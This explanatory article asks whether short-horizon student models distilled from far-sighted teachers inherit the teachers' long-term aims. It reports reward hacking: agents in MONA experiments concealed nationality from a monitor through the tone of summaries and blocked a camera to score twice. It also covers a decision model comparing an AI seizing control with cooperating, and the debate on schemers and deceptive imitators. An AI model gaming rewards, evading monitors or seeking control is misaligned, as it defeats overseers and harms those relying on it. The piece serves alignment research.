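# Whether short-horizon AI models inherit long-term aims from the models they are distilled from

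## Distillation, short horizons and what it means to inherit an aim

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to save money, because large language models are expensive to run and a smaller student can often do many of the same tasks. Distillation may also be useful for safety. If a powerful teacher plans far ahead and may have undesirable aims, a developer could train a student only on the teacher's answers to small, self-contained tasks. The developer would hope that the student learns the teacher's skills without its long-term aims, but the student might still inherit those aims.

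### How a student learns from a teacher

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name, building on earlier work in which Rich Caruana and collaborators compressed a group of models into one. They started from the observation that a classifier's wrong answers carry information. Given a picture of a BMW, a good network assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but a far larger one than it assigns to "carrot". An ordinary label discards that difference. Hinton and colleagues therefore trained the student on the teacher's whole set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. Because a confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one answer, they first divided the network's raw scores $z_i$ by a "temperature" $T$:

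$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A higher temperature flattens the distribution and makes the small probabilities large enough to learn from. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained alone, made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets.

Hinton and colleagues then left every 3 out of a student's training images. The student still recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test set, and 98.6% after they corrected a single setting that made it give that answer too rarely. It could learn about 3s because the teacher's probabilities for images of 2s and other digits showed how much each image looked like a 3. Omitting something from the training examples therefore does not guarantee that the student will not learn it.

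AI companies now routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that distillation is also used to make models for specialised fields such as the life sciences. Some distillation happens without permission. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Developers also use distillation to merge models. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in different domains and distilled them into one student. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging two models, one expert in reasoning and multi-step tasks and the other in safety and conversation.

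A language-model student can learn from its teacher through three kinds of signal. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) gives a loss (the quantity that training reduces) for each. Here $c_t$ is the prompt plus all the text before position $t$, and $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the next token.

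In sequence distillation, the teacher writes responses $y$ and the student learns to predict them token by token:

$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T} \sum_t \log \pi_S(y_t \mid c_t)$$

This requires only the teacher's text, so it works even for someone whose sole access to the teacher is a public website. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) trace the method to Kim and Rush (2016).

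Logit distillation also uses the teacher's text, but at each position the student has to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid c_t)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot \mid c_t)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are identical.

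In on-policy distillation the student writes the text, and the teacher's probabilities serve as the correction:

$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S} \sum_t \big[\log \pi_S(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid c_t)\big]$$

Suppose the teacher predicts the next word in a sentence, giving "ships" a probability of 60%, "trains" 39% and "balloons" 1%. Sequence distillation trains the student on one word drawn from that distribution, most often "ships", while logit distillation trains it on all three probabilities. In on-policy distillation, if the student writes "balloons" after giving it a probability of 10%, the loss at that position is log(0.10/0.01), about 2.3, and training makes the word less likely.

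The on-policy method exists because a student trained only on the teacher's text gets no guidance on how to continue after its own mistakes. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from imitation learning in which an error rate of ε per step leads to a total error that grows with εT² over T steps. DeepSeek's on-policy loss compares the student and teacher over the whole vocabulary at each position, because scoring only the sampled token often made training unstable.

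None of these losses contains a term for a response's later effects in the world. Whether this means that a student distilled on short tasks must be short-sighted depends on which of several senses of "short-sighted" is meant.

### Three kinds of short-sightedness

An agent's horizon is how far ahead consequences count. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial, error and numerical reward, researchers usually express it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent maximises

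$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for 37% of its face value. With γ = 0.5, a reward only ten steps away counts for a tenth of one per cent, and with γ = 0 nothing counts except the present step. The unit matters as much as the number. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on short-sighted training, end a step wherever a reward arrives or the environment responds. A thousand-token answer to a single question can therefore be one step.

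Researchers use "myopia" for at least three things. Myopic training scores each action without regard to its later consequences, which in reinforcement learning means setting the discount factor γ to zero. Myopic behaviour looks short-sighted from outside, such as taking a small reward now over a large one later. A model has myopic cognition if it disregards later consequences when it chooses an action. Each can occur without the other two.

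Suppose a strong engine scores each move a chess student makes, and the student gets no reward for winning the game. The student's training is myopic, but the engine's scores depend on what happens many moves later, so the student earns high scores by playing like a far-sighted player, and quite possibly by calculating ahead like one. Farquhar and colleagues give the more familiar example of language models, which produce coherent paragraphs even though they are trained only to predict the next token.

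A perfectly patient agent can behave short-sightedly. The economics paper *Myopia and Discounting* models agents who value the future as much as the present but can forecast it only through noisy simulations. They sensibly adjust each estimate towards a prior guess, and adjust more for distant events. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay $t$, the agents choose on average as if they multiplied future rewards by 1/(1 + αt), a well-known formula for human impatience, where α sets the steepness of the discount. With better forecasts, they would look more patient even though their preferences were the same.

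The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* uses a toy example to show how an agent's cognition can be myopic when its training and behaviour are not. An agent can press a button that brings it +1 now and −10 in the next episode. An agent that weighs both episodes doesn't press it. Neither does an agent whose only aim, at every moment, is not to press the button. A developer could have produced this second agent by rewarding it over both episodes, and it passes up the immediate point just as a patient agent would, but the next episode plays no part in its choice. More generally, any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. The reverse mismatch is also possible. *Partial Agency*, an essay on the same subject, describes an optimising process inside a network that gives short-sighted responses on the training set while holding longer-range values.

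Measurements on real models show the same difficulty. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) examines how a small distilled model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chooses between sooner and later rewards. Language models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people do, which suggests patience. In another test, the small model chose between a modest payout in six months and a large one in ten years, with a deadline that only the six-month option could meet. It picked the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. A model that prefers later rewards on a questionnaire may therefore still be unable to plan for them.

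The term also has a narrower, technical use. When a language model predicts its fiftieth token, it reuses internal results that it computed at the tenth, so in ordinary training an error at the fiftieth position also adjusts the computation at the tenth. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) use "myopic training" to mean training that blocks this adjustment. Standard next-token training is therefore not myopic in their sense, even when every task is a single short reply. In a synthetic task designed to test for the effect, they found clear evidence that ordinary training teaches a model to prepare information it will need only later. The effect was weaker in natural language, though it grew with model size.

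### Four things a student could inherit

"Inheriting an aim" is just as ambiguous. Suppose a teacher model has run a company's purchasing for years and chooses its actions so that Acme will become the only supplier. A developer distils it into a student using only single-email tasks, such as summarising a quote or answering an invoice.

The student might learn only to act as the teacher did on the cases shown, for example by summarising quotes in the same way. If the two models agree on new emails of the same kind, that is evidence that the student has learned to do this, and such agreement is roughly what the training loss measures. It is very little evidence of how the student would act in other situations.

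The student could pick up a general bias, such as a tendency to speak well of Acme in stories, travel advice or any other context. Researchers can detect such a bias by comparing the student's responses to unrelated prompts with those of a control student, identical except that its teacher lacked the trait. Most work on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it, measures something like this. Askin and colleagues found that students picked up a tendency to give harmful answers through all three training signals. But a bias is not yet an aim, because a student can favour Acme in every sentence without choosing any of those sentences for its effect on Acme's future.

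A student might also learn what its teacher was aiming for without adopting that aim, because knowing the aim makes the teacher's emails easier to predict. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* makes this distinction for schemers, AI systems that secretly work against their developers, since a distilled model might predict or imitate a schemer without being one. The evidence would be a student that continues the teacher's plan accurately when the prompt presents the text as the teacher's, or describes the plan when asked, but behaves ordinarily without such prompts. The distinction could matter in practice because, according to Redwood Research, further training on text from a harmless model would probably remove an imitation, since the student acted like a schemer only to copy one. This is still conjecture, and people disagree about whether a model that copies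 a far-sighted agent closely enough can still be only imitating it.

Finally, the student could have the aim itself, meaning that it selects actions because they bring about Acme's dominance, including in situations the emails never covered. The best test is a case in which the bias and the aim favor different actions. For example, if one more large order for Acme this month would trigger an audit and end the contract, a student with only the bias would still recommend Acme, while a student with the aim would recommend a rival this time. The same test works in the button game if pressing loses a point immediately but gains ten in the next episode. An agent whose aim is never to press would still refrain, while one that cares about later reward would now press. Evidence for the aim would be stronger still if the student found new routes to the outcome when the usual one was blocked, and did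 so over more steps than any training example contained.

A negative result on such a test is harder to interpret. A student may have the aim but lack the skill to act on it, so the experimenter should first check that the student can pursue a comparable aim when openly assigned one. A negative result in one setting also may not hold in others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, allows for the possibility that a system has undesirable long-horizon goals in some contexts and harmless short-horizon ones in others.

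### Why a developer might want a short-horizon student

The same Google DeepMind document explains why horizons matter. The risk it treats as most concerning is deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pursues a long-horizon goal that it knows differs from the one its developers want, and deliberately disempowers humans to achieve it. This kind of deception gives up something now for a later gain, and power is also mostly useful later, so an agent with no stake in later outcomes has much less reason to deceive in this way or to seek power.

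Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, puts numbers on this with a simple model. An agent earns reward $r$ per step, and at each step humans shut it down with probability $p$. It can cooperate, or it can seize control at a one-time cost $C$, lose one step's reward, and run forever. The two policies are worth

$$V_{\text{cooperate}} = \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}, \qquad V_{\text{seize}} = -C + \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}$$

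With a 1% chance of shutdown per step and γ = 0.99, cooperation is worth about 50 steps' reward, and seizing control is worth 99 minus the penalty for doing so. The agent therefore gains from a takeover unless the penalty exceeds about 49 steps' reward. With γ = 0.5, cooperation is worth 1.98 and seizing control at most 1, so the agent loses from a takeover even if there is no penalty. Without a penalty, the two values are equal at γ = 1/(1 + √p), which is about 0.91 here. A lower γ thus makes a takeover less attractive. The exact threshold is less reliable than this direction, because the model assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the agent maximises discounted reward.

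Farquhar and colleagues provide some experimental support. They had a language model first write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. It did not learn to do this when they rewarded each step separately, so that the first step gained nothing from success at the second. They caution that myopic training only removes the incentive for such strategies. A model could still pursue one for another reason, such as a "character" its developers had instilled.

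Myopic cognition doesn't entirely rule out deception either. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses refraining from pressing the button as a stand-in for deception, since both give up reward now for reward later. An agent with a discount factor of zero may still refrain if it expects its predecessors to reason exactly as it does, because their restraint spares it the −10. If pressing instead harms every agent after the thousandth step, an agent that sees more than a 10% chance that it is already past that step will refrain for its own immediate benefit. These cases are odd and require an agent that reasons in a rather particular way.

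To train a capable model myopically from the start, an overseer has to judge in advance which steps will turn out well, and the model cannot learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Distillation seems to avoid these problems because the teacher already has the skill. According to Redwood Research, copying what a model learned through reinforcement learning back into its base model (the pretrained network it started from) takes far fewer resources than the reinforcement learning did, and the developer can choose which tasks to collect the teacher's text on.

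However, the γ in Saklakov's model describes the agent's own choices, whereas a developer controls only the horizon of the training. The experiment by Farquhar and colleagues also does not show that limiting the training horizon would limit the horizon of a distilled model's choices. It tested a strategy that the model had to discover through reward, while a distillation teacher may already have such a strategy and leave traces of it in its outputs. Redwood Research considers it plausible that the exact distribution of a teacher's text contains enough information for training to rebuild a similar internal structure in the student, even if no single example shows anything wrong.

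The first question is whether short-horizon training removes a teacher's long-term dispositions or only makes them harder to see. The second is which choices about the data and the starting student model affect the answer. The data choices are what the teacher writes about, what the developer filters out, and which of the three signals the student receives. No published experiment appears to have distilled a teacher with a known long-term goal into a student trained only on single steps and then tested the student for that goal. For now, any answer has to rely on theory and on experiments with simpler traits.

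## How one-step training can pass on long-term planning

A training loss that covers a single step can still produce far-sighted behaviour, because the student copies actions that the teacher selected for their long-term effects. The student only needs to learn which actions the teacher took, without working out why they help later.

### What a refusal reveals

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a game in which pressing a button brings +1 now and −10 in the next episode. For a teacher with discount factor γ, pressing is worth 1 − 10γ and not pressing is worth 0, so the teacher doesn't press when γ is above 0.1.

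For a teacher with γ = 0.9, pressing is worth −8, so the teacher refrains. A developer then trains a student to predict that choice. The student's training loss depends only on the probability it gave to refraining in this one state, so the later penalty of 10 points does not appear in it. A student that learns to refrain still gives up one point now and avoids losing ten later, as a far-sighted agent would.

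A one-step objective limits what an imitator would plan for itself, but it does not stop the imitator from copying plans already present in the teacher's actions. According to *Open Problems with Myopia*, an agent that cares only about imitating well at the present step would never imitate badly now to make its job easier later. For example, it would not give a person an overly simple plan so that it could more easily imitate the person carrying it out.

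How much do those actions reveal about the teacher's horizon? Suppose the teacher chooses with some randomness, picking each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value (a softmax choice at temperature 1). Then

$$P(\text{refrain} \mid \gamma) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,1 - 10\gamma}}$$

The far-sighted teacher, with γ = 0.9, refrains 99.97% of the time, while a teacher with γ = 0 refrains 26.9% of the time. One example of refraining is therefore about 3.7 times as likely under the far-sighted teacher. Three independent examples are about 51 times as likely, and ten are about 500,000 times as likely. Someone who initially thought the two teachers equally likely to have produced the data would be 98% confident after three examples that it was the far-sighted one. Training doesn't carry out this calculation, but these ratios measure how much evidence the data contain about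 the teacher.

The refusals are much weaker evidence of how far-sighted the teacher is. A teacher with γ = 0.5 refrains 98.2% of the time, so one refusal favours γ = 0.9 over γ = 0.5 by only 1.02 to 1, and it would take about 220 refusals to reach 51 to 1. Yet the two teachers would act differently if the −10 arrived ten episodes after the press, because pressing would then be worth about −2.5 to the teacher with γ = 0.9 and almost +1 to the teacher with γ = 0.5. A student could copy the original refusals perfectly and still have little information about how its teacher would act at longer delays.

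These figures assume that the student is trained only on the teacher's choices, as in sequence distillation. Logit distillation also provides the teacher's probabilities. The teacher's log-odds of refraining are 10γ − 1, so anyone who knows the payoffs and the choice rule can calculate γ exactly from the probabilities in a single state. On-policy distillation corrects a short-sighted student quickly. Such a student presses 73% of the time, while the teacher presses only about 0.03% of the time, so each press adds about 7.7 to the loss.

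Now replace the button with one that pays +1 and has no later cost. Both the far-sighted and the short-sighted teacher press it 73% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1, and it stays at 1 after a million examples. Even the teachers' exact probabilities are no help, because they are identical. In this model, visible actions reveal a teacher's horizon only where a longer horizon would change the choice. (A real network's outputs may also carry traces of its traits where its choices look ordinary, which is a separate route.)

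A developer can't rely on short tasks to hide the teacher's long-term aims, because a short task can have long-term effects. In the earlier example, the purchasing model's plans for Acme may not affect how it summarises a quote, but they may decide which supplier it recommends, even in a one-line email. If one email in a hundred contains such a choice, and each choice is as strong evidence as a refusal to press the button, then 300 emails contain the same 51-to-1 evidence as three refusals. The developer would have to select tasks by whether concern for later consequences could change the answer, and a task's length is a poor guide to that.

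Strong evidence that the teacher is far-sighted also does not guarantee that the student will be. In the button game, the fixed rule "never press" fits the data as well as far-sighted planning does. Games with far more possible situations give a better idea of what students learn, because a short list of rules won't work well in them.

### Chess players that copy a search engine

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, chooses moves by searching through a very large number of possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this planning a network could learn without doing any search itself. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They trained transformers, the type of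 network behind language models, to predict these estimates. The trained network scores every legal move in the current position and plays the one with the highest score.

The largest student, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorisation cannot explain this, since almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Against other chess programs, the student's rating was only 2299, compared with 2713 for its teacher, a version of Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons why the student rated lower against programs than against people, including that people tend to resign lost games while programs play on. They could not say whether larger models would match the teacher. The 2025 paper *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*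 uses the same method with the newer Stockfish 17 as the teacher.

An estimate of the chance of winning is already a forecast of how the game will end, so this student received more help than one that sees only actions. A student that copies only Stockfish's preferred move is closer to the button example. In a comparison using small networks, such a student solved 65.7% of a set of chess puzzles, so the moves alone were enough to pass on a good deal of the teacher's foresight. A student that learned the estimates solved 83.3%, though much of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, because each position supplies around thirty estimates but only one best move.

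One of the student's weaknesses involves a distinction that its teacher, Stockfish, could make but the training data left out. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports how many moves the mate will take. Ruoss and colleagues converted all of these reports into a 100% chance of winning, which erased the difference between a mate in three and a mate in five. In overwhelmingly winning positions, the student then sometimes drifted from one winning plan to another, and it occasionally drew or even lost. The researchers had to use Stockfish to help it finish such games.

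### Look-ahead inside the networks

Strong play alone doesn't show how a network chooses its moves. It might recognise patterns that usually go with good moves, or it might have learned to work through future moves internally. Most research on this question has examined Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search. The policy network, which proposes moves, also learns by copying a search. Leela plays games against itself, and the policy network learns to match how often the search visited each move in a given position.

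Ruoss and colleagues compared both engines with and without search:

| Player | Searches during play | Rating in their tournament | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student trained on Stockfish's estimates | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela's policy network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with 400 search simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network as it solved about 22,500 puzzles that a weaker version had failed. The network keeps separate internal information for each square of the board. The researchers replaced the information on one square at a time with what the network had computed for a slightly altered position, and measured how this changed its choice of move. Replacing the information on the square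 where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's reply, lowered the log-odds of the correct immediate move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares lowered them by only 0.55. A simple classifier could also predict the player's following move from the network's internal state with 92% accuracy.

Later studies found that this look-ahead extends further and covers more than one option. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, detected information about the player's fourth move, although the signal was faint and varied greatly with the type of position. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one promising line of play, the network often switched to another. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*,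 traced the computation through a newer Leela network and also found look-ahead. The internal features that mattered most for its two leading moves overlapped by only about 7% on average, which suggests that the network evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel.

A network can also look ahead correctly and then play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's policy network had the winning move in an intermediate layer but gave a different answer at the end. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured safe, quiet moves over the sacrifices that most of the solutions required. When the researchers changed the network's internal state to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The mistake did not come from the teacher, because the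 search that Leela's network learns to copy would have put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The network had probably learned a preference for safety that works in ordinary games and applied it to these puzzles, where it led to the wrong move.

Short-sighted choices in a test do not show that a distilled student cannot plan, since something else may be overriding its planning.

The Leela results don't cleanly demonstrate that copying alone produces look-ahead, because Leela's network has a second output that learns to predict the final result of the game. The two outputs share most of their layers, so some of the look-ahead may come from that second task. None of these four studies looked inside a network trained only on Stockfish's moves or estimates. They also focused mostly on difficult puzzles, where look-ahead is especially useful. Pure copying can probably teach a network to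 look ahead, given how well the Stockfish students play, but this evidence doesn't prove it. It also doesn't establish whether such a network has winning as its goal.

### Approval in place of copying

One-step training can also produce far-sighted behaviour without copying a far-sighted expert. In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method from Farquhar and colleagues, the agent tries out its own actions and a far-sighted overseer scores each one. The researchers designed MONA to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its developers did not want, especially when the hack takes several steps.

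Ordinary reinforcement learning counts later rewards too, so a reward late in the episode reinforces the early actions that made it possible. MONA drops all the later rewards and adds an approval score $r^A$ to the immediate one. In state $s_t$, the agent learns to choose the action $a_t$ that maximises

$$r(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

The approval score is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. In practice, the agent completes whole episodes, and the developer then cuts them into single steps, adds the approval score to each step's reward, and trains on each step as a separate episode. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another AI model. It should not see what the action led to.

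In the button game, an overseer that foresees the later penalty and discounts it by a factor of 0.9 gives pressing an approval score of −9. Adding the immediate reward of +1 brings the total to −8, the same value that pressing had for the far-sighted teacher, so the agent learns not to press. If the overseer overlooks the later penalty, it gives an approval score of zero and the agent learns to press. The agent's behavior therefore depends on the overseer's foresight.

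Unlike copying, this can produce an agent better than the expert the scores are based on. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward that an expert would collect afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that perfectly maximises the MONA total will do at least as well as that expert, because at each step it can choose a better action than the expert would have. The chess student that plays the move with the highest predicted estimate relies on much the same principle.

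The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the programming task, ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests for its own code. A separate language model scored the ten tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Over ten runs with each method, the ordinary agents earned more reward in training than the MONA agents, but their programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. The set-up was somewhat artificial because the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to program badly to leave room for improvement. They believe that this affected learning in subtle ways.

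In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the researchers' data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. Agents received +1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. Ordinary training produced agents that scored above this limit with almost no penalties from the monitor. They had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. One agent described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but described an English teacher with identical finances as having an extremely low margin. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to their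 results.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in two and collect the reward twice. Agents trained with a long enough horizon learned to do this, but agents trained with MONA and accurate approval did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural-network version, taken from the original researchers' released data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes, though this behavior appeared in only two out of three ordinary training runs. The MONA agent never did this, and it completed the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

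These benefits depend on how the overseer decides what to approve. Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval in the loan task on actual results. They passed each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval score. Reward hacking returned, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model. In the extreme case, where the overseer waits for the final outcome and scores every earlier step by it, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

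Relying on the overseer's judgement also lowers performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a mistake, so MONA would probably not have taught the program to play it. The method also does not prevent hacks that fit inside a single step, such as code that lists the expected answers to the tests. For these reasons, the researchers advised in 2025 against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose reward hacking could still mostly be detected and corrected by developers. They intended it for much more capable systems.

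Those results relied mostly on overseers that the researchers had designed or could compute exactly. For Camera Dropbox, Heath tried a more realistic overseer that used simple classifiers, trained on examples to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to the hack. The best agent never hacked, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. Most configurations had a single run of at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

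For a developer worried about a teacher's long-term aims, the important choice in MONA is therefore the overseer. If the purchasing model that favours Acme scored the student's emails, it could give higher approval to those that made the company more dependent on Acme. The student would learn to write such emails, even though no step was trained on rewards that came later. Farquhar and colleagues did not test an overseer with long-term aims, but nothing in the method would filter such aims out. The developer would need a different overseer that is trustworthy and can recognise which of the student's steps are good.

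## Whether copying a far-sighted agent amounts to sharing its goal

A student that has learned to plan could use the skill to work out what the teacher would do and copy it, or to pursue the teacher's goal. The two are hard to tell apart from the student's behavior. In the earlier example, a purchasing student whose goal is to make Acme the only supplier would recommend a rival if one more order for Acme would trigger a damaging audit. A good enough imitator would also recommend the rival, because the teacher would have. The two students would act differently if they found a way to help Acme that the teacher would have missed, since only the one with the goal would have a reason to use it.

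Researchers have debated whether a pure imitator is possible, and whether training would produce one, mostly through argument and thought experiments.

### The case for a harmless imitator

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, argued in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021) that such an imitator could be both very capable and safe.

A myopic imitator's objective is to make its next action as close as possible to the one another agent would take. If the student's email matches the one the teacher would have written, the student has met that objective, whether or not Acme gets the order.

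Even if an imitator doesn't share a far-sighted agent's goal, it may reason at length about consequences, because they explain the agent's choices. A historian working out what order a general would give next likewise has to think about how the war might unfold, but needn't want the general to win. According to Hubinger, this reasoning lets the imitator carry out long and difficult tasks.

The next premise is that a myopic imitator has no motive of its own for deceptive alignment, because it has no stake in later outcomes. If the agent it imitates is safe, the imitator should be safe as well. Its other faults would also be easier to find, because testers could take its behaviour at face value, and they could retrain it whenever it did something they didn't want.

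An imitator might try to get more computing power so that it could imitate better. Hubinger replies that this motive disappears if the objective scores actions rather than states of the world, and cites Alex Turner's proof that the usual incentive to gain power vanishes for objectives defined over an agent's own actions and observations. The imitator also needs a stable idea of what counts as its action. If it learned more about computers and came to count everything its data centre did next week as part of its present action, its objective would no longer be short-sighted.

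Hubinger's usual example of something to imitate is HCH, an imagined setup where a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. HCH would be far too inefficient to run directly, so a model would have to predict HCH's answers.

### Where the far-sightedness goes

In the discussion under Hubinger's post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the imitator's short-sightedness was irrelevant. His example was designing a system of tiny machines that must work together for days. He argued that whatever produces a successful design has solved a far-sighted problem. It doesn't matter if its parts look short-sighted, just as it doesn't matter that a computer's transistors contain no model of the future. A commenter called TekhneMakre restated this as a kind of conservation law, under which an AI whose plans succeed in bringing about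 particular distant results must have reasoned about distant results. Yudkowsky endorsed this version.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, guessed that Yudkowsky would go on to say that the imitator may be short-sighted, but HCH is now the far-sighted part, and so the part that is dangerous or, more realistically, not capable enough. A commenter called dxu, also trying to reconstruct Yudkowsky's view, argued that an imitator must copy the agent's planning to do the useful work, but would then also copy any deception, because deception comes out of the same planning. In dxu's account, a developer would need a filter about as complex as human values to separate the wanted plans from the unwanted ones.

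Hubinger accepted much of this, including that an imitator of a far-sighted agent must understand how to reason about distant consequences and that an imitator of a deceptive agent will deceive. Hubinger's solution is to imitate something that isn't deceptive. But Hubinger rejected the step from reasoning about the future to caring how it turns out. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who joined the thread, suggested a clearer reading of this position, in which the imitator is far-sighted about the world where the imitated agent acts but short-sighted about its own training. For example, an imitator of a purchasing manager would plan next year's orders, but it wouldn't write today's email to influence how its developer will retrain it.

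This makes the argument less useful for distillation, because Hubinger needs a safe agent to copy and a distilled model's teacher may have undesirable aims. A myopic imitator of the purchasing model would still favour Acme, and it would hide this wherever the teacher would have hidden it. But it would not itself aim at Acme's success, so it would resist correction only where it was copying the teacher's resistance. That could still be valuable, since Redwood Research's expectation that further training on harmless text would remove an imitated scheme depends on the imitator having no such aim.

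### Why training would produce an imitator at all

The researcher Richard Ngo asked Hubinger why a model trained to imitate HCH wouldn't end up with HCH's long-term goals. Ngo thought the goals would be much more natural to learn than the concept of imitating HCH, because the model has to do the long-term planning in either case.

The training data can't easily settle this, because any short-sighted objective has a far-sighted twin that leads to the same choices. Let $M(s,a)$ be the score an imitator gets for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Now take a patient agent with discount factor γ and give it the reward

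$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. The second term cancels whatever the agent could gain by steering towards states with higher scores. The long-run value of each action then comes to exactly $M(s,a)$, so the patient agent and the imitator always choose alike.

For example, suppose the imitator scores 1 for matching the teacher and 0 for anything else. With γ = 0.9, the patient agent receives 0.1 for each match and −0.9 for each mismatch. Matching forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. One mismatch followed by perfect matching is worth −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0. These totals equal the imitator's scores for a match and a mismatch.

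A student can match a far-sighted teacher by imitating its actions or by pursuing the same goal. If the teacher always takes the best action for its goal, a student that pursues that goal with equal skill will match it at every step. It would then have the same training loss as a student that cares only about matching the teacher, so the loss could not favour either.

Real teachers make mistakes, and a student that imitates the teacher should handle them differently from one that pursues its goal. For example, the purchasing model might consistently misread one supplier's discount, which affects one email in 50. An imitator learns to repeat the error. A student that pursues the goal correctly might give the mistaken answer a probability of only 1%, for a loss of about 4.6 on each such email, or 0.09 per email on average. This creates only weak pressure towards imitation, and the student could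 avoid this loss by pursuing the goal and memorising the exception. A developer could test a finished student by checking whether it repeats the teacher's mistakes when they get in the way of the goal. But a student that repeats the error may still have learned the teacher's goal, along with its false belief about the discount.

Hubinger argued that a myopic imitator would be safe if someone could build it, but agreed with Ngo that a model trained only to imitate HCH would most likely acquire some other objective that happened to produce similar behaviour. Hubinger's plan therefore requires tools that can recognise a myopic agent from its internal structure. Developers would use them early in training, before the model was capable of deception, and would then make sure that further training kept the model myopic. Hubinger guessed that building these tools would be the hardest part. Ordinary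 distillation has no such checks, so Hubinger's argument gives little reason to expect it to produce a myopic imitator.

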